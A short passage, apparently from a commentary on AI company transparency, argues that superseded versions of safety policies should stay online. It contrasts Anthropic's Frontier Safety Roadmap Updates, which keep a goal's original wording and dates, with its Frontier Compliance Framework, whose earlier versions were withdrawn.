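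Old versions have to stay online as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this well for safety goals. For example, it keeps the original wording of a goal to build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks, with its target date of January 2027 and its completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic hasn't done the same for its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found a changelog that described four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody could check the changelog against them.
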